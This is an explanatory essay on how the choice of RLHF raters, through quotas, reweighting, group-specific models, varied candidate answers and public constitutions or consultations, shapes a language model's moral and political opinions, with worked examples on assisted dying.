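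Pretraining may also shape a model's moral opinions. Hagendorff attributes the political lean to later training rather than to web text, but Ceron and colleagues found matching stances in most base models. Pythia was trained on The Pile, which had the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents among the four pretraining datasets they studied. Fulay and colleagues' Pythia models may therefore have leaned left before they were trained on facts. Training the same models with the true and false labels shuffled would help separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of training on facts.

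Either way, these reward models acquired a political lean without learning from anyone's preferences between answers. A left-leaning reward model is therefore not proof that its raters lean left. Raters with any political views might produce a similar result if they consistently chose the more accurate answer.

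## Choosing a different rater pool

A developer who dislikes a model's moral opinions will find it easier to recruit new raters than to replace the web text the model was trained on. Whether a skewed rater pool is a flaw depends on what the raters are meant to do.

### Three roles for raters

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, as representatives of a public, to decide how the model behaves.

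Suppose a developer has to choose how a chatbot answers someone who asks whether assisted dying should be legal. The table applies Coyne's roles to this case and splits evidence into its two kinds.

| Role | Question for the raters | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | People who choose as the designers would | Error |
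| Evidence about a fact | Which answer describes the risks and safeguards correctly? | People with relevant knowledge, such as palliative care doctors and dying patients | Mostly error |
| Evidence about opinion | Which answer would most people here accept? | A representative sample, or people who know local opinion well | Part of the result |
| Authority | Which answer should the chatbot give? | A random, representative sample of the public | A dispute to settle by a fair procedure |

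If raters only extend the designers' judgement, they don't need to represent the public. Coyne thinks InstructGPT's raters mainly played this role, because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and tested candidate raters for agreement with them. On this view, anyone who objects that the raters didn't represent the public is objecting to the designers' control.

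Authority is harder to establish, because a single contractor has no authority to decide what a chatbot tells millions of people. Coyne argues that a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative selection of the population and the developer agrees to be bound by its decisions. A developer can't consistently treat raters as the public's representatives while removing those who disagree with its own labels. A developer that does both may appear to share responsibility for the model's behaviour while keeping control.

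Coyne recommends different raters for different questions. Designers can choose a chatbot's tone, people with relevant knowledge can check a drug dose, and a community sample can report what counts as offensive. For political controversies such as assisted dying, on which reasonable people persistently disagree, Coyne favours authority. But Coyne also sees a reason to leave decisions with developers, because it is then clear who is responsible for any harm.

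### Arguments for and against representative pools

The fairness argument for a representative pool is that a chatbot's default behaviour affects people who have no say in it. Such a pool gives each group influence in proportion to its size, which is easier to defend than giving influence to whoever signed up with a vendor.

González Barman and colleagues also argue that the blind spots in one point of view often become visible only when it is compared with another. They cite primatology, where researchers emphasized the role of males in social hierarchies until more women entered the field. On this view, no single rater has to be balanced, because balance can come from combining people with clear and opposing positions.

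One reply is that majorities can be wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about voting, is often cited in favour of large groups. It shows that their majorities are very reliable when members judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. But if each member is more likely to be wrong, enlarging the pool makes a wrong majority more likely.

People affected by a harm may also recognize it when most others do not. In the DICES conversation about a "lynching tree", most Black raters called the chatbot's reply unsafe and most White raters did not. A majority vote in a pool that matched the US population could therefore miss the problem.

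This is an argument for diversity, which Coyne distinguishes from representation. A diverse pool includes a wide range of people, while a representative one includes them in proportion to their numbers. To learn how answers about assisted dying might hurt disabled people, a developer could make them a far larger share of the pool than they are of the public. Their experience would be good evidence about that harm, but it would not settle what the law on assisted dying should be, which disabled people also disagree about.

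Matching public opinion may also be the wrong goal. If 60 percent of a country supports assisted dying, a chatbot that argues for it in 60 percent of conversations matches national opinion without helping any one user think the question through. A supporter of assisted dying may still prefer a chatbot that presents both sides. The developer also has to choose which public to match, since there is no obvious reason why a representative sample of Americans should decide what Brazilians read.

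### Quotas and weights

The most direct way to change a rater pool is to set quotas and recruit until each group reaches its target share. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) did this for part of Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The quota-based subsets include 2,215 raters and are balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in each country. The researchers avoid calling them representative because they did not balance for education or region.

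Quotas correct a rater pool only for the traits they cover. A 70-year-old who rates chatbots online may not think like most people of that age, and a pool with the right mix of ages can still lean heavily to one political side. Random samples mostly did better than single-group samples in PRISM's simulation, but the simulation did not include model training.

Developers can instead keep the existing pool and reweight it, so that training counts some ratings more than others. Each rating's loss is multiplied by:

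weight = group's share of the public / group's share of the ratings

Suppose people aged 65 and over are 20 percent of the public but only 50 of a pool's 1,000 raters, or 5 percent, and every rater judges one pair of answers. Each older rater gets a weight of 0.20 / 0.05 = 4, and each younger rater gets 0.80 / 0.95 = 0.84. If 20 percent of the older raters and 55 percent of the younger ones choose answer A, which supports assisted dying, the share for A is:

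without weights: 0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.55 = 0.53

with weights: 0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.55 = 0.48

The weights turn a narrow majority for A into a narrow majority against it. Under the idealized formula for RLHF, with β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equally often, the trained model would give A 31 percent of the time instead of 79 percent.

The cost is a loss of precision. A standard approximation from survey statistics gives the number of equally weighted raters who would provide the same precision:

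effective sample = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

Here the result is 1,000² / (50 × 4² + 950 × 0.84²), or about 680, so weighting reduces the effective sample size by roughly 320 raters. The older group's figure of 20 percent comes from only 50 people and has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The weighted total of 48 percent has a margin of about 3.4 points, so the majority of the public could be on either side. A quota sample with 200 older raters would halve the older group's margin.

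Small pools make the problem much worse. In a pool of 40, about the size of InstructGPT's, 5 percent is two people, and each would carry a tenth of the total weight. If one of them changed their mind, the weighted share for A would move by 10 points. Weighting also can't correct for a group that is missing from the pool.

The weights also have to be based on each group's share of the ratings rather than its share of the raters. If the 50 older raters worked slowly and supplied only 2 percent of the ratings, each of their ratings would need a weight of 10.

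### Separate models for groups

Training a single model means compromising between groups, so a developer might train one for each group instead. The smallest groups would then have the least data. In a pool of 1,000 raters who each made 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, 50 older raters would supply 3,350 comparisons and the other 950 raters about 64,000. Christian and colleagues found that removing most of the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. A model trained on a small group's ratings might therefore keep many of its base model's preferences.

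The developer would also have to decide which model each user gets. Guessing from age or nationality would often be wrong, because people within a group disagree so much. Letting users choose avoids guessing but could give them a chatbot that mostly confirms what they already think. Models of individual raters, like those in *Jury Learning*, avoid grouping people but need many ratings from each person.

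### The answers raters choose from

All these methods change who the raters are, but raters can choose only among the answers the model gives them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would prefer an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model writes four secular answers, a religious rater cannot express a preference for one that draws on faith.

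To find out how often this happens, the researchers commissioned a YouGov survey of 15,000 people, separate from the dataset's raters, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips, and chose among four answers. The researchers had prepared three of the answers, two with opposite values and one balanced, and the fourth was a Llama model's default reply.

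The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. In every country, people's choices varied widely on both dimensions. The English answers of 21 language models were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that these answers matched only 41 percent of people's preferences.

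Some of the spread among people is probably chance, since each person's position on a dimension came from only about seven choices. But chance is a poor explanation for the models' lack of variety. When a model wrote four answers to the same prompt, an average of 15 percent of these sets included a traditional answer and 30 percent included a survival-oriented one.

The researchers then tested what models could learn from such answers. They used PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o choose whichever answer was closer to a given value, such as tradition. This simulates a pool in which every rater favors the same value, a more extreme change than any real recruitment could achieve. They trained two Llama models with SFT, DPO and GRPO, and had GPT-4o compare the trained models with the originals.

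With ordinary answers, the trained models won close to half of the comparisons, about what we would expect if training had changed nothing. This was true even for PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models. The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Training on choices among these answers raised the win rates to around 70 to 90 percent.

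GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results, so the win rates measure how well the models learned GPT-4o's criteria for each value. On a hand-labelled test, GPT-4o was correct on 86 percent of traditional and secular answers and 78 percent of survival and self-expression answers. Its errors can't easily explain the improvement, because it applied the same standard to all the datasets.

The result fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that the answers in ordinary preference pairs usually take nearly the same position. When they do, changing the rater pool makes little difference, which is why Community Alignment offers raters deliberately varied answers. The tuning experiments did not use those raters' choices, so they do not measure how much the broader pool adds.

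### A constitution from the public

The public can also shape the written principles that an AI judge applies. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, asked Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the process and the model they trained with the results.

The 1,002 participants were a representative sample of US adults by age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. The researchers could not set quotas for race because the survey company's tools did not support them. Participants cast 38,252 votes on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own statements. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense and rules that training could not implement,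 275 statements remained.

An algorithm sorted the participants into two groups by how they voted. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus:

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

They added statements in order of score, highest first, until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cutoff at a score of 0.723. A statement with 95 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.76 and passes. A statement with unanimous support in the larger group but only 50 percent support in the smaller one scores 0.50 and fails, even though about 82 percent of all participants would support it.

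The formula is stricter than majority rule because either group can block a statement, though *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the formula doesn't help a minority get its own rule adopted, and it tends to remove the contested principles for which the choice of public would matter most. The two groups are also based on voting patterns, so a small religious or ethnic minority could be outvoted in both.

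Participants mostly agreed with each other. Excluding passes, votes on the median statement split about 88 to 12 between agreement and disagreement. Roughly half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human ratings of helpfulness. The two models scored about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics, and raters found them similarly helpful. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

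On OpinionQA, however, the public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to those of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attribute this to the model refusing more often to give an opinion, probably because participants had asked for impartiality. A model can therefore follow the public's wishes more closely while matching its opinions less, so a low opinion alignment score isn't necessarily evidence that developers ignored the public.

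General principles also leave much undecided. Under the public constitution, the model should give balanced information that reflects all sides, but also the answer that contributes most to "the good of humans". Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, so its pretraining could influence how it weighs them.

### OpenAI's public consultation

OpenAI asked people about specific answers instead of general rules. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports a study of about 1,000 English-reading people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each person read 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four answers to each, and explained the rankings.

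OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave. Participants agreed with these rankings about 80 percent of the time. This figure depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the document, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

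Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. According to *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a summary of the results by the software vendor OwnYourAI, one adopted change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as the content does not exploit a person's or group's characteristics to manipulate them.

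OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that many participants supported. It rejected political content tailored to particular audiences because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and it postponed erotica for consenting adults until it had better safeguards.

In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence and OpenAI kept the authority. A company has good reasons to keep a veto, since the participants judged single answers and had no occasion to consider mass manipulation. But the public had no binding vote, and OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

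The same study also asked people to rate criteria for a good answer on a scale from −10 to 10 and to write their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts in *CoVal*. The criteria often conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is to avoid moral or religious commentary and another is to include the Islamic context.

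In a follow-up with 982 people, some of them first-time participants, Hitzig and colleagues tested whether the criteria predicted preferences between new answers. Individual participants preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60 percent of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching it on about 75 percent of pairs.

The researchers also made a shorter version with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and they warn that it often reflects the dominant views in the pool. In one prompt, a parent wanted help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short version for this prompt includes a criterion against expressing personal opinions and another that requires the model to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones.
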